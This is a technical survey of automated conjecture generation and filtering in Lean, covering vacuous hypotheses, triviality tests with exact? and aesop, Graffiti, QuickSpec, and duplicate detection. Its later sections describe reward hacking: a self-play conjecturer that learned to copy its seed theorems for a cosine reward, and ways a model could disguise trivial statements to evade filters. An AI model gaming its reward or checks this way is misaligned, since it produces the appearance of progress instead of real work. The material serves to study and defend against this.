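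- Without a > 0, the theorem is still provable. If b and c are positive and abc = 1, then a must be positive anyway. By symmetry, b > 0 or c > 0 could go instead.

A program can remove only one of the three positivity conditions. Removing two allows the solution given above with two negative numbers, for which the conclusion is false. The program therefore has to remove hypotheses one at a time and test the shorter statement after each removal.

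None of these results shows that the theorem is vacuous. The conditions on the sum and the product even look essential, because both are needed for the contradiction.

*ProofPatch*, a tool for reviewing Lean statements, automates this check. After dropping a hypothesis, it replays the original proof, runs nine automatic provers, tries to prove the negation and tests random values. One example is the theorem that n − m + m = n for natural numbers with m ≤ n. Without m ≤ n, random testing finds n = 0 and m = 1, for which Lean computes 0 − 1 + 1 = 1. The tool labels this a candidate counterexample because the kernel has not checked it. The check took 0.4 seconds.

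If the original proof still works after the hypothesis is removed, it never used that hypothesis. If the proof fails, the hypothesis may still be unnecessary, because a proof of the example that mentions `ha` by name breaks when `ha` is removed, even though another proof exists without it.

*ProofPatch* also has a False check, and it runs both checks on every statement before a reviewer sees it. On 1,527 labelled statements, 88% to 96% of those flagged by its formal evidence did misstate their originals. These percentages don't show how many bad statements went unflagged, which could be many.

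Counterexamples are often hard to find even with trained models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, dropped hypotheses from 321,929 proved theorems to create about 575,000 possible counterexample problems. This took at most 0.71 seconds per theorem on average. They then trained one model to propose counterexamples and another to prove them in Lean. The pair found and proved a counterexample for 49% of 3,000 held-out problems with one attempt and 54% with nine. In the remaining cases, either the dropped hypothesis was unnecessary or the models missed a counterexample.

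Checking for unneeded hypotheses often gives false alarms if the aim is to find empty statements, because good theorems often have unneeded hypotheses too. In `fermat`, for example, the hypothesis c > 0 follows from the others, since aⁿ + bⁿ is positive when a and b are.

The table gives the correct result of each check for four statements. A limited search might not reach it.

| Statement | Proof of False | Existing proof with VacQ | Witness | Hypotheses that can go |
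|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example, a⁵ + b = 2026c | Exists | Compiles | None | Any one of a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 |
| Same hypotheses, conclusion a² ≥ 0 | Exists | Fails if the proof is `sq_nonneg a` | None | All |
| `padded`, from earlier | None | Fails | x = 1, y = ∛2 | All |
| `fermat` | Exists, and is the theorem itself | Depends on how the proof ends | None | c > 0 |

### Why no algorithm can settle every case

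No algorithm can decide in every case whether a theorem's hypotheses are consistent. Suppose the only hypothesis of a theorem about a natural number t is that a certain computer program stops after exactly t steps. Some t satisfies this hypothesis if and only if the program eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always decide consistency could also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

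Searching for a proof of False and for a witness at the same time doesn't avoid the problem, because both searches may run forever. An example is the hypothesis that t encodes a proof of a contradiction in Lean's own logic. If that logic is consistent, no such t exists, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem Lean cannot prove this.

Many useful special cases are decidable. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm for polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, which covers the hypotheses of the example, although its running time grows steeply with the number of variables. Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has integer solutions. How hard a conjecture is to check depends heavily on its subject.

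### Vacuity in hardware verification

*ProofPatch* presents its False check as an application of vacuity detection, a technique from model checking. A model checker explores every state that a hardware design can reach to determine whether a property always holds. A typical property is that every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. A design that never sends a request satisfies this property vacuously.

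In the late 1990s, Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM defined a property as passing vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything without changing the result. They reported that about 20% of properties typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the property, the design or the assumptions about its surroundings. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended the method to a more expressive language for properties and showed that it is enough to replace each part with "true" or "false".

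This definition covers both contradictory and unneeded hypotheses. Replacing the acknowledgement with "false" turns the property into the claim that no request ever occurs, as in the False check. Replacing the request with "true" corresponds to dropping a hypothesis. Model checkers can also produce an "interesting witness", a run of the design in which a request occurs and receives its acknowledgement.

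The main difference is that the hardware design has finitely many states, so a computer with enough time and memory can get a definite answer for each replacement, whereas in Lean each replacement can start an open-ended search. The 20% figure is also weak evidence about self-play, because the engineers were not rewarding anyone for writing properties that were hard to verify.

### Two contradictions in compiled Lean code

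The CombiBench theorem about periodic words comes from problem C6 on the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Given an infinite word of the letters a and b whose smallest period N is greater than 2ⁿ, the task is to find at least n finite words U such that Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word. The early Lean version was contradictory because it did not exclude 0, which counts as a period of every word.

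Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a short proof of False. Since N is greater than 2ⁿ, 0 is less than N, and Lean confirms that 0 is a period by unfolding the definition. Even a modest prover could find this proof by trying to derive False from the hypotheses.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also automated the False check, using two tactics to try to refute a theorem's hypotheses: `omega` for linear arithmetic on whole numbers and `simp` for simplification. The automated check takes little enough compute to run on thousands of problems, but it would probably miss the contradiction in the example, which involves multiplying real numbers. Their audit found 398 mechanically proven defects, counting vacuous theorems, false statements and improper axioms together.

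The contradiction in *Beyond LLM Judge* is much harder to spot. It comes from a project to formalise the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work from the US standards institute NIST. Formula 7.13.5 approximates the zeros of the Fresnel integral C(z), the complex numbers z where C(z) = 0. The source lists the zeros whose real and imaginary parts are both positive, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version assumed instead that the real parts increase along the list, and that the list includes every such zero.

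No list can satisfy both assumptions, because whichever zero comes first, another has a smaller real part. Zeros far along the source's list have tiny imaginary parts, and swapping the real and imaginary parts of a zero gives another zero, so some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0.

This statement passed the check that translates Lean code back into English and every other method the project compared. The opaque-conclusion test flags it, but the project created that test after a review of the proof had found the contradiction, so this result is not independent evidence that the test works. A short search for a proof of False would probably have failed, because the contradiction depends on where the zeros lie. Recompiling the proof avoids that difficulty by reusing work the prover has already done.

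### Contradictory targets and conjectures in self-play

Bailey and colleagues took several steps to remove false theorems from the SGS target set, but none to remove vacuous ones. Their search for proofs of negations could not catch vacuous theorems, because proving a negation requires showing that some case satisfies the hypotheses and violates the conclusion, and no case satisfies the hypotheses of a vacuous theorem.

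The last filter used GPT-5 mini to remove unprovable problems. Its prompt counts a problem with contradictory premises as solvable, so the filter let vacuous problems through by design. Some of the 3,323 remaining targets may therefore be vacuous. Earlier filters had removed problems that existing provers solved easily, so any contradictions left are probably hard to spot.

A vacuous target would count as solved once the prover found the contradiction in its hypotheses. Until then, SGS would keep prompting the conjecturer for helpful lemmas, and the most helpful lemma would be one that exposed the contradiction.

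No published work appears to measure how often conjectures in self-play are vacuous. Bailey and colleagues measure difficulty, quality scores, the use of "or" and the length of conclusions. The audit in *CompassPlay* counts renamed copies. Onda and colleagues filter conjectures with a syntax check, `exact?` and `aesop`, but a vacuous statement can pass all three if its contradiction is hard to find.

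Such a measurement would need little computing power. Eight attempts to prove False for every SGS target would equal the number of attempts SGS makes at its targets in one round. Each proved conjecture would need only one recompilation of its existing proof with VacQ, followed by a search if that fails. The number of statements with a proof of False would be a lower bound on the number that are vacuous. Statements with a witness are not vacuous, so subtracting their number from the total would give an upper bound.

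## How can immediate consequences of known lemmas be detected?

A conjecture can have consistent hypotheses, and need all of them, yet still follow from a library lemma in one step. Most systems look for such conjectures with Lean's own automation, usually by searching the library with `exact?` and running a general proof search with a tactic such as `aesop`.

### Searching the library and running a tactic

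`exact?` looks for an existing theorem whose conclusion matches the goal and whose conditions follow from the hypotheses. For example, if the hypotheses are a ≤ b and 0 ≤ c, and the goal is ac ≤ bc, it finds Mathlib's lemma that multiplying both sides of an inequality by a nonnegative number preserves the inequality.

`aesop` simplifies the goal, splits it into parts and applies rules that library authors have marked for its use. It can chain many such steps, but it does not search the whole library.

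Each test therefore misses statements that the other catches. One of the 24 statements that Porto tested was that n is even if and only if 2 divides n. None of the six automatic tactics proved it, although it is already a lemma in Mathlib. By contrast, `exact?` could miss the earlier example "6 divides 7⁵⁰ − 1", because the general lemma has n − 1 where this statement has 6. A tactic that does arithmetic can prove it by calculation.

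### From 12,289 conjectures to 3,776

Onda and colleagues built their 2025 pipeline, LeanConjecturer, around these two tests. It gives OpenAI's o3 model a Mathlib file and asks for variations on the file's theorems, "as many as possible", without proofs. A program then adds the imports and context, because models that write these themselves often refer to libraries that do not exist.

A conjecture passes if Lean accepts its statement with the placeholder `sorry` as the proof and neither `exact?` nor `aesop` proves it. Conjectures that Lean accepts and `exact?` fails to prove go into a new file, even if `aesop` proves them, and that file becomes the model's input for the next round. Onda and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on each of 40 Mathlib files.

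| Stage | Conjectures left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 12,289 | |
| Accepted by Lean as valid statements | 10,950 | 1,339 (11%) |
| Not proved by `exact?` | 4,130 | 6,820 (62%) |
| Not proved by `aesop` | 3,776 | 354 (9%) |

`exact?` removed by far the most, 62% of the valid conjectures. This figure includes repeats of the model's own output as well as conjectures already in Mathlib, because `exact?` could also use the conjectures from earlier rounds. `aesop` removed few, partly because it ran only on what `exact?` had left.

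The counts also depend on whether the prompt asks for many conjectures. One of the Mathlib files, on commutators in group theory, contains a single theorem. Without "as many as possible" in the prompt, the model produced one invalid conjecture from this file. With the phrase, it produced 412 conjectures, of which 108 were valid and could not be proved by `aesop`.

### What gets through

Onda and colleagues print some of the conjectures that a prover later verified. They concern three weaker versions of openness in topology. The interior of a set is the largest open set inside it, and its closure is the smallest closed set that contains it. A set is semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior, pre-open if it lies inside the interior of its closure, and alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. Mathlib defines interior and closure but not these three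 notions, so the file defines them itself:

```
def PreOpen (A : Set X) : Prop := A ⊆ interior (closure A)

theorem preopen_empty_set : PreOpen (∅ : Set X)
```

The empty set is a subset of every set, so this theorem needs only one Mathlib lemma. The list also includes the same fact for semi-open and alpha-open sets. A search by conclusion misses the lemma because `PreOpen` is a new definition and no Mathlib theorem has a conclusion about it. The `aesop` tactic also does not normally unfold a definition unless told to. It may still be able to prove some theorems on the list, since the pipeline keeps conjectures that `aesop` can prove as training material.

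At least seven other theorems on the list have unnecessary hypotheses. One is that the interior of an alpha-open set is alpha-open. This is true of the interior of any set, because interiors are open and, by another theorem on the list, every open set is alpha-open. Even with that other theorem available, `exact?` could fail to find this proof, because it has to combine two lemmas.

The list also contains better results, such as the fact that the closure of a pre-open set is semi-open. Onda and colleagues call this straightforward to prove but interesting because it links the two notions.

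False statements pass both tests because they have no proof to find. One example is the claim that the intersection of two semi-open sets is semi-open. On the real line, the intervals [0, 1] and [1, 2] are both semi-open, but their intersection is the single point 1, which has an empty interior and so is not semi-open.

The 3,776 conjectures are therefore only candidates. In a separate set of 192 LeanConjecturer topology conjectures, not filtered by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 47 with 128 attempts at each, and further training raised this only to 50. The rest are a mix of false statements and true ones that the prover failed to prove.

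### Wording, tactics and time limits

Porto's novelty checker uses more tactics. It runs `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` for up to 10 seconds each, then `aesop` for up to 30, and counts success with any of them as evidence that the theorem is trivial. If all six fail, it looks for the theorem with a Mathlib search engine and, if that finds nothing, runs `exact?` for 15 seconds. It counts success with `exact?` as evidence that the theorem already exists. The Lean tests take at most 95 seconds per statement, less than half the 200 seconds that STP allows for one proof attempt.

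In the run that Porto reports, the tactics gave the expected answer for all 22 statements that had one. The other two had no clear expected answer, and Porto counts them against the tool, for a score of 22 out of 24.

Earlier runs misjudged triviality in both directions. Porto considers it non-trivial that a connected graph without cycles is a tree, but `tauto`, a tactic for pure logic, once proved it. The Lean version had defined a tree as a connected graph without cycles, so the conclusion only repeated the hypotheses, and it was arguably right to call that version trivial. In the other direction, `aesop` timed out, as described earlier, on a more complicated version of the theorem about four even numbers. Both verdicts changed when the formal wording changed, although the informal theorems stayed the same.

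A tactic may also have a famous theorem built in. For example, `norm_num` has a shortcut that proves √2 is irrational. Porto did not want to call that theorem trivial, so the checker skips `norm_num` whenever the word `Irrational` appears in a statement. This is a reasonable fix for that theorem, but it also disables one of the six tests for every other statement containing the word.

Porto's 24 statements are mostly textbook theorems and deliberately trivial facts, so they provide little evidence about borderline cases, which a trained conjecturer often produces.

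The verdicts will also change as tools improve. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) describes `grind`, a newer tactic that assumes the goal is false and derives consequences from the hypotheses and marked lemmas until it reaches a contradiction. Neither Onda and colleagues nor Porto used `grind`, which would probably now prove some of the 3,776 conjectures that survived in 2025.

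### Testing against earlier results

A system that saves the theorems it proves can test new conjectures against them as well as against Mathlib. The system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* does this, and it also shows the saved theorems and their proofs to the conjecturer and the prover in later rounds.

Testing new conjectures against accepted but unproved ones, as well as known lemmas, removes duplicates within a round, but it also lets a false conjecture eliminate a true one. For example, if the false claim that the intersection of two semi-open sets is semi-open were accepted first, the filter would discard the true version, which assumes one of the sets is open, because `exact?` would prove it from the false claim.

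The experiment used the same three topological notions, renamed P1, P2 and P3 so that the model could not rely on memorized facts about them. The goal was to rediscover a published theorem that the intersection of two alpha-open sets is alpha-open. To check for success, the researchers placed the theorem at the end of the generated library and ran `exact?`. If `exact?` succeeded, the library contained the theorem or something that immediately implied it.

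Over 20 runs, the system proved 106 theorems per run on average and found the target in 5 runs. A simpler loop, in which the model wrote each statement together with its proof, produced 328 theorems per run and never found the target.

The difference follows from how each loop samples theorems. Let s(T) be the probability that the model writes statement T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt at a proof succeeds. In a simplified model, the chance of getting theorem T from one statement is

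- s(T) × r(T), if the model writes the statement and its proof together
- s(T) × (1 − (1 − r(T))ᴺ), if it writes the statement first and then makes up to N attempts

If an easy theorem has r = 50%, a hard one has r = 1%, and the model is equally likely to state either, the simpler loop produces the easy theorem 50 times as often. With 16 attempts per statement, the model has about a 15% chance of proving the hard theorem and is almost certain to prove the easy one, so the ratio falls to about 7. Separating the two steps, as STP and SGS already do, therefore reduces the share of easy theorems without any triviality test.

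With a generated library as context, the model re-proved the target in 7 of 80 attempts, and in none of 80 without one. The proof printed in the paper cites none of the generated theorems, so they apparently helped as examples of technique rather than as lemmas. Some could have served that purpose even if they were immediate consequences of known results.

### Graffiti's test for new information

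Programs compared new conjectures with earlier ones long before language models existed. In the mid-1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti proposed inequalities between numerical properties of graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. It checked them against a database of graphs and soon produced far more true but uninformative statements than anyone could read.

Fajtlowicz's solution was the Dalmatian heuristic. As *The Optimist* (2024) describes it, a new bound must hold for every graph in the database and be stronger than all earlier bounds for at least one of those graphs.

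Davila (2024), in *Automated Conjecturing with TxGraffiti*, gives a table of nine small graphs that is convenient for an example. The quantity to bound is α, the largest number of vertices of which no two are joined. The bounds use n, the number of vertices; μ, the largest number of edges that share no vertex; and δ and Δ, the smallest and largest number of edges at any vertex. Five of the nine graphs are:

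| Graph | α | n − μ | n − δ | Δ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Four vertices, all joined | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Star with three arms | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Double star | 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Two triangles joined by an edge | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Suppose the program first proposes α ≤ n − μ. This holds for all nine graphs, and there is no earlier bound to compare it with, so the program keeps it. The program next proposes α ≤ n − δ, which is weaker on the double star but gives a bound of 1 instead of 2 on the triangle, so the program keeps it too. The third proposal, α ≤ Δ², holds for all nine graphs but never improves on the first two, so the program rejects it.

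The rejected bound is also false in general, since a ring of ten vertices has α = 5 and Δ² = 4, but no graph in the table is a counterexample. Graffiti's conjectures have only passed a check against examples, whereas a statement that `exact?` proves must be true if the theorems it relies on are.

*Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) describes a version of the heuristic that keeps a bound only if it is exact for some graph on which no earlier bound was exact. That version gives the same results here, because n − δ is exact for the triangle and n − μ is not.

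Both surviving bounds have very short proofs. For the first, the chosen set contains at most one end of each of the μ separate edges, so at least μ vertices lie outside it. For the second, any chosen vertex has at least δ neighbours, all outside the set. The Dalmatian heuristic thus measures whether a bound adds information about the examples, so it can accept a bound that is easy to prove and reject one that is hard to prove.

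AutoGraphForge (Pastorek, 2026), a current descendant of Graffiti, adds a test for logical consequence. It uses a list of 559 known relations and a linear program, a standard optimisation method, to search for a weighted average of known bounds that is at least as strong as the new one. For example, the number of vertices one must remove to disconnect a graph is at most δ, and also at most the number of edges one must remove, so it is at most the average of the two. The linear program can find this bound even if no single lemma in the list states it, whereas `exact?` would need such a lemma.

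Trivial conjectures still got past the filter. One survivor was that a graph with radius at most k is connected, although the program defines radius only for connected graphs. Pastorek audited 100 of the 6,522 survivors, chosen because their bounds were exact for many graphs, and classed 49 as known results, 2 as consequences of stronger survivors and 1 as having an unnecessary condition. Pastorek found no evidence that the other 48 were trivial or false.

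### Removing equations that follow from earlier ones

QuickSpec, a program that discovers equations about a given set of functions, avoids generating many consequences of known lemmas. It builds expressions from small to large and evaluates them on random inputs. *Hipster* (2014) explains that QuickSpec groups expressions that appear to be equal, then takes equations from each group. As soon as it finds an equation, it uses that equation to simplify larger expressions.

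*Conjectures, Tests and Proofs* (Johansson and Smallbone, 2021) gives an example with natural numbers. Once QuickSpec has found that x × 0 = 0, it considers no expression that contains x × 0, so it never proposes (x × 0) + y = y, which would add nothing to 0 + y = y. For addition, multiplication and greatest common divisors together, it finds 23 equations in total, in about five seconds.

A check against known lemmas can miss a redundant theorem that was found before the lemma that implies it. QuickSpec kept x(y + y) = y(x + x), equation 8 on the list, because it had not yet found equation 10, xy + xz = x(y + z), which implies equation 8 when combined with xy = yx. Similarly, `exact?` can remove a weak theorem that arrives after a stronger one, but it can remove one that arrived earlier only if the system retests its library.

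QuickSpec can be thorough because it only handles equations up to a fixed size, sometimes with a simple condition. Statements in Lean can have any form, and no general procedure reduces them to a simplest version.

### Scoring distance from famous conjectures

*Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) proposes a measure of non-triviality that involves no proof search. It starts from 18 well-known conjectures about prime numbers. Using the literature, Das scored each conjecture from 1 to 10 on six properties: how many equivalent forms it has, how strong the proof methods would have to be, how many related results exist, how easily a computer can check cases, how much work builds on it, and how many links it has to other hard problems.

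Writing θ for a conjecture's six scores, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (θ − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − m)

Here m is the average of the 18 score vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores vary and how they vary together. The distance measures how unusual a combination of scores is. The final non-triviality score, between 0 and 1, is the share of reference conjectures that are no farther from the average than the conjecture being scored. The Riemann hypothesis gets 1 by construction. Chowla's conjecture, a deep statement about patterns in prime factorisations, gets 0 because it is closest to the average, so a low score does not mean a conjecture is trivial.

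For a new conjecture, a program estimates the six scores as a weighted average of the reference scores, giving the most weight to conjectures with the most similar text and estimated profile. Even a trivial statement therefore cannot score below the lowest reference score. For example, there are obviously no more twin prime pairs than primes up to x, but this claim's estimated score for equivalent forms would be at least 4, because none of the 18 reference conjectures scores lower. Das acknowledges that estimates cannot leave the range of the reference set, but presents this as a reason why unusual conjectures may score too low.

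One of Das's own examples shows how far this measure is from a test based on proof. HypothesiX, a system built on GPT-5, conjectured that there are at most B(x) + 2 twin prime pairs up to x, for every x ≥ 7 and every squarefree Q divisible by 6. Here B(x) is a sum over the pairs of remainders r and r + 2 that are both coprime to Q. Each pair contributes the number of primes up to x that leave remainder r on division by Q or the number that leave remainder r + 2, whichever is smaller.

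This conjecture is false as stated, though the measure places it between the twin prime conjecture and the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, another deep open problem. Das checked it for Q = 30 and Q = 210 up to a million, but it fails for Q = 330 at x = 13. There are three twin prime pairs up to 13: (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13). The only primes up to 13 that do not divide 330 are 7 and 13, which are not two apart, so B(13) = 0 and the bound is only 2. Das did not expect the conjecture to be false but suggested that, if it was, the constant 2 might be too small to cover the small primes, which is the problem here.

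Das states that the score deliberately ignores whether a statement is provable, and that a conjecture far from all known ones may be either important or malformed. The score could help a mathematician see which known problems a new conjecture resembles, but it cannot detect immediate consequences of lemmas. By contrast, when `exact?` succeeds, it produces a proof that anyone can inspect.

### Disguising a trivial statement

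Since "trivial" in the proof-based tests only means that a certain tool succeeded in time, a conjecturer rewarded for passing one could learn to make easy facts look unfamiliar. The simplest way may be to join two library theorems with "and":

```
theorem glued (n : ℕ) : (∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p) ∧ Irrational (√2) :=
  ⟨Nat.exists_infinite_primes n, irrational_sqrt_two⟩
```

The proof consists of the names of two Mathlib theorems, one for the infinitude of primes and one for the irrationality of √2. `exact?` can find either theorem alone but should fail on their conjunction, because no single theorem matches it. Porto's six tactics did not prove the infinitude of primes, so they should not prove the conjunction either.

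Splitting the conclusion and running `exact?` on each half would catch this example. The conjecturer could still get past this check by chaining two lemmas, as in the theorem about interiors of alpha-open sets, or by introducing a new definition, as in the theorem about the empty set.

Another option is to measure the length of the proof. *ImProver 2* (2026) describes a system that trains a model to rewrite Lean proofs and can reward it for dividing them into separate lemmas. To avoid rewarding trivial lemmas, the system counts a lemma only if its proof takes more than two steps and the rest of the proof uses it. It also discards duplicates and restatements of the main goal. However, a model that writes its own proofs could presumably use three steps where one would do. In self-play, where the prover writes the proofs, measuring the shortest of several accepted proofs would make this harder.

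The idea that a conjecturer would learn these disguises is an inference from how the tests work, since no published training run appears to have rewarded a conjecturer for making `exact?` and `aesop` fail. The models in LeanConjecturer and in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* were not trained on the filters' results, so the trivial theorems that got through did not come from training to evade the filters. The closest observation is from the long SGS run without a Guide, where the conjecturer was rewarded for difficulty and later wrote conclusions full of "or".

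In self-play, checking conjectures with `aesop` may reveal little that the pass rate doesn't, since a prover that knows the tactic can call it and succeed on most attempts. A prover that writes whole proofs has to remember a lemma's name to cite it, so a direct instance of an obscure lemma may have a low pass rate and earn a high reward. `exact?` searches the library, so it could detect such instances when the pass rate misses them.

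## When do conjecturers restate known theorems, and how are restatements caught?

The reward in *CompassPlay*'s Lean experiment of September 2026 shaped what the conjecturer wrote, unlike the filters in LeanConjecturer. The reward depended on a conjecture's similarity to a proved theorem, called its seed, and the conjecturer learned to copy. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for reward were close copies of their seeds.

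### The cosine reward

Two conjectures with the same pass rate get the same difficulty reward, even if training on one would improve the prover far more. *CompassPlay* uses gradients to estimate how much a conjecture would improve the prover. When a model trains on a proof, each of its parameters changes slightly, and the gradient is a list of numbers that determines the direction and relative size of those changes.

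In the Lean experiment, each conjecture starts from a seed that the prover has already proved, whereas SGS starts from unsolved targets. The conjecturer sees the seed's statement. *CompassPlay* computes one gradient from the seed's proof and another from up to four accepted proofs of the conjecture c, and rewards the cosine of the angle between them:

reward(c) = g(c) · g(seed) ÷ (|g(c)| × |g(seed)|)

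The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and |g| is the length of a gradient. The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In a model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give a reward of 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

A small training step of size η on the conjecture lowers the prover's error on the seed's proof by about η × g(c) · g(seed). Dividing this dot product by the lengths of the two gradients gives their cosine, which prevents the conjecturer from raising its reward with larger gradients. For example, replacing (4, 3) with (8, 6) doubles the dot product but leaves the cosine at 0.96.

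The researchers wanted conjectures that train the same skills as the seed's proof. But a copy of the seed with the same proof has the same gradient, so the cosine between the two gradients is 1, the highest possible. Renaming the variables changes the gradient only slightly, because most of the proof stays the same.

Limiting difficulty did not prevent restatements. A conjecture qualified for reward only if its pass rate was above zero and no higher than the 70th percentile of its batch, so a copy of a hard seed could still qualify, as in STP.

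### How many conjectures were copies

*CompassPlay* counted a conjecture as a copy if more than 80% of its tokens overlapped with the seed's. With the cosine reward, copies made up 96% of qualifying conjectures at round 75 and 71% at round 115. With the difficulty reward, the share fell below 1% by round 40, probably because the prover had already trained on the seed's proof and could easily prove copies.

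The audit for pure renamings compared each conjecture with its seed after standardising names and spacing. The columns give shares of the qualifying conjectures in one round of each run:

| Reward | Round | Identical after standardising | At least 90% overlap after standardising | Over 80% overlap in the raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 39 | 77.50% | 92.20% | 91.06% |
| Difficulty | 39 | 0.27% | 2.45% | 0.54% |
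| Cosine × novelty | 40 | 1.01% | 4.48% | 1.46% |

The first column of percentages counts pure renamings. Each run happened only once, but the gap between 77.5% and 0.27% is too large to be chance. The other runs also show that a conjecturer copies when the reward favours copies, not simply because it sees a seed.

Copying also depends on whether the conjecturer can see the theorem its conjectures are compared with. *CompassPlay*'s coding experiments computed the reference gradient from 32 mathematics problems that never appeared in the conjecturer's prompts, and used no safeguard against copying. *CompassPlay* did not try a hidden reference in Lean.

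### Multiplying by novelty

The remedy was to multiply the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward(c) = cosine × (1 − J)

J is the Jaccard similarity of the conjecture and its seed, which is the number of distinct tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens found in either. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. The inequality `known`, from an earlier example, shows how the calculation works:

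```
theorem known   (a b c : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b) (hc : 0 ≤ c) : a * c ≤ b * c
theorem renamed (x y z : ℝ) (hxy : x ≤ y) (hz : 0 ≤ z) : x * z ≤ y * z
theorem trans   (a b c : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b) (hc : b ≤ c) : a ≤ c
```

If each name, number, bracket and sign counts as one token, and the word `theorem` and the theorem's name are left out, `known` and `renamed` each have 12 distinct tokens. They share seven: the two brackets, the colon, ℝ, ≤, 0 and the multiplication sign. Together they have 12 + 12 − 7 = 17 distinct tokens, so J = 7/17, or about 0.41, and the pure renaming keeps 59% of its cosine reward.

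The third theorem states that ≤ is transitive, which is a different fact. But all ten of its distinct tokens also occur in `known`, so J = 10/12 ≈ 0.83, and its cosine is reduced by 83%. Token overlap ignores the order of tokens and gives a variable's name the same weight as an inequality sign.

Renaming lowers the overlap less in longer statements. If a copy renames k of the seed's n distinct tokens, the overlap is (n − k) ÷ (n + k), which exceeds 0.8 only when n is greater than 9k. A copy with five new names, as in `renamed`, would be flagged only if the seed had more than 45 distinct tokens.

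The novelty factor still worked well in practice. The share of copies, measured by raw overlap, stayed below 0.5% from round 60 to round 150. This measure could miss short theorems with entirely new names, but the audit that would catch them covers only round 40. In that round, 4.48% of conjectures were near-copies once names were standardised, about three times the 1.46% that raw overlap flagged. The difficulty run had 2.45%, so some of these near-copies are probably unrelated to the cosine reward.

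### Effect on the number of targets solved

*CompassPlay* also tested each part of the reward by itself. The table compares the number of targets solved with the difficulty run, averaged over rounds 15 to 115:

| Reward | Copies at round 115 | Average lead over the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.2% | +3.1 targets |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 targets |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 targets |

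Rewarding novelty alone eliminated copies but did worse than rewarding difficulty, which makes sense because a conjecture can be worded differently from its seed without being useful. More surprisingly, the run full of copies did not perform worse.

These leads are small compared with the total. After 150 rounds, the run with the combined reward had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets and the difficulty run 2,010, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. The combined run reached 2,010 targets in 93 rounds, using 2,787 GPU-hours, 40% fewer than the difficulty run's 4,652. Few new targets are solved late in training, so even a small lead can correspond to many rounds. The experiment is strong evidence about copying, but with one run per method it is only weak evidence about which reward trains the better prover.

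### Comparing text and structure

*CompassPlay* compares each conjecture only with its own seed. A conjecture that copied a different known theorem would count as new, so a fuller check has to search a whole library or dataset.

The simplest check is exact matching, which STP uses to remove duplicates, but it misses a copy if even one variable has been renamed. Standardising variable names fixes that. Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProofEvolve* for 20,554 proved statements from Lean Workbook, which supplied STP's targets. They removed 6,935 renamed copies and 2,651 near-duplicates, almost half of the total, leaving 10,968 statements. These duplicates come from a fixed dataset rather than from self-play, but a conjecturer that draws seeds from such a dataset can easily restate one seed while working from another.

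Standardised names do not help if a copy also puts its hypotheses in a different order or swaps the sides of an equation. Leßmann, Henniger and colleagues (2026), in *Hashing Theorems Modulo Rewrites and Binder Permutation Enables Equivalence Search*, handle these changes by reducing every statement to a normal form. One of their examples is this pair, in which m ∣ n means that m divides n:

- For all natural numbers m and n, if 0 < n, then if m ∣ n, then m ≤ n.
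- For all natural numbers n and m, if some k satisfies n = mk, and 0 < n, then m ≤ n.

Their program replaces m ∣ n with its definition and applies eight rewriting rules, such as merging nested "if" statements into one list of hypotheses and splitting "and" into separate hypotheses. Both statements end up with the same hypotheses and conclusion, apart from order and names. The program then computes a signature that doesn't depend on order or names, and compares only statements whose signatures match, which makes it practical to search a whole library. It checked 286,264 statements from Mathlib and two smaller Lean libraries in about half an hour on a rented server.

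It found 1,747 redundant proofs. About half looked like deliberate variants, according to an automatic classification that nobody checked by hand. Mathlib's duplicate checker standardises names and sorts the outermost hypotheses, but it missed 1,020 of the 1,742 pairs of independently proved duplicates. In 527 of the missed pairs, the statements differed mainly in orientation, such as having the two sides of an equation swapped. Unintended restatement is thus common even in a carefully reviewed library, and simple checks miss much of it.

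Comparing normal forms catches a restatement only if the normalisation rules cover the changes made to the original theorem. Leßmann and colleagues list several changes that their rules leave out, including De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (p and q)" into "not p or not q". A conjecturer trained against this check could learn to use such changes to get restatements past it, although nobody has tested this.

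### Similarity scores and model judges

Similarity scores can catch looser rewordings, but they also flag theorems that are different. Ye and colleagues measured the overlap of short token sequences, which preserves some information about token order, and used a threshold of 0.8.

Comparing embeddings can identify problems that are worded differently but similar in meaning. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) uses embeddings to filter duplicates because exact matching and edit distance (the number of changed characters) missed renamed and lightly reworded copies. It treats two problems as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.75, a threshold chosen by weighing missed duplicates against distinct problems wrongly removed.

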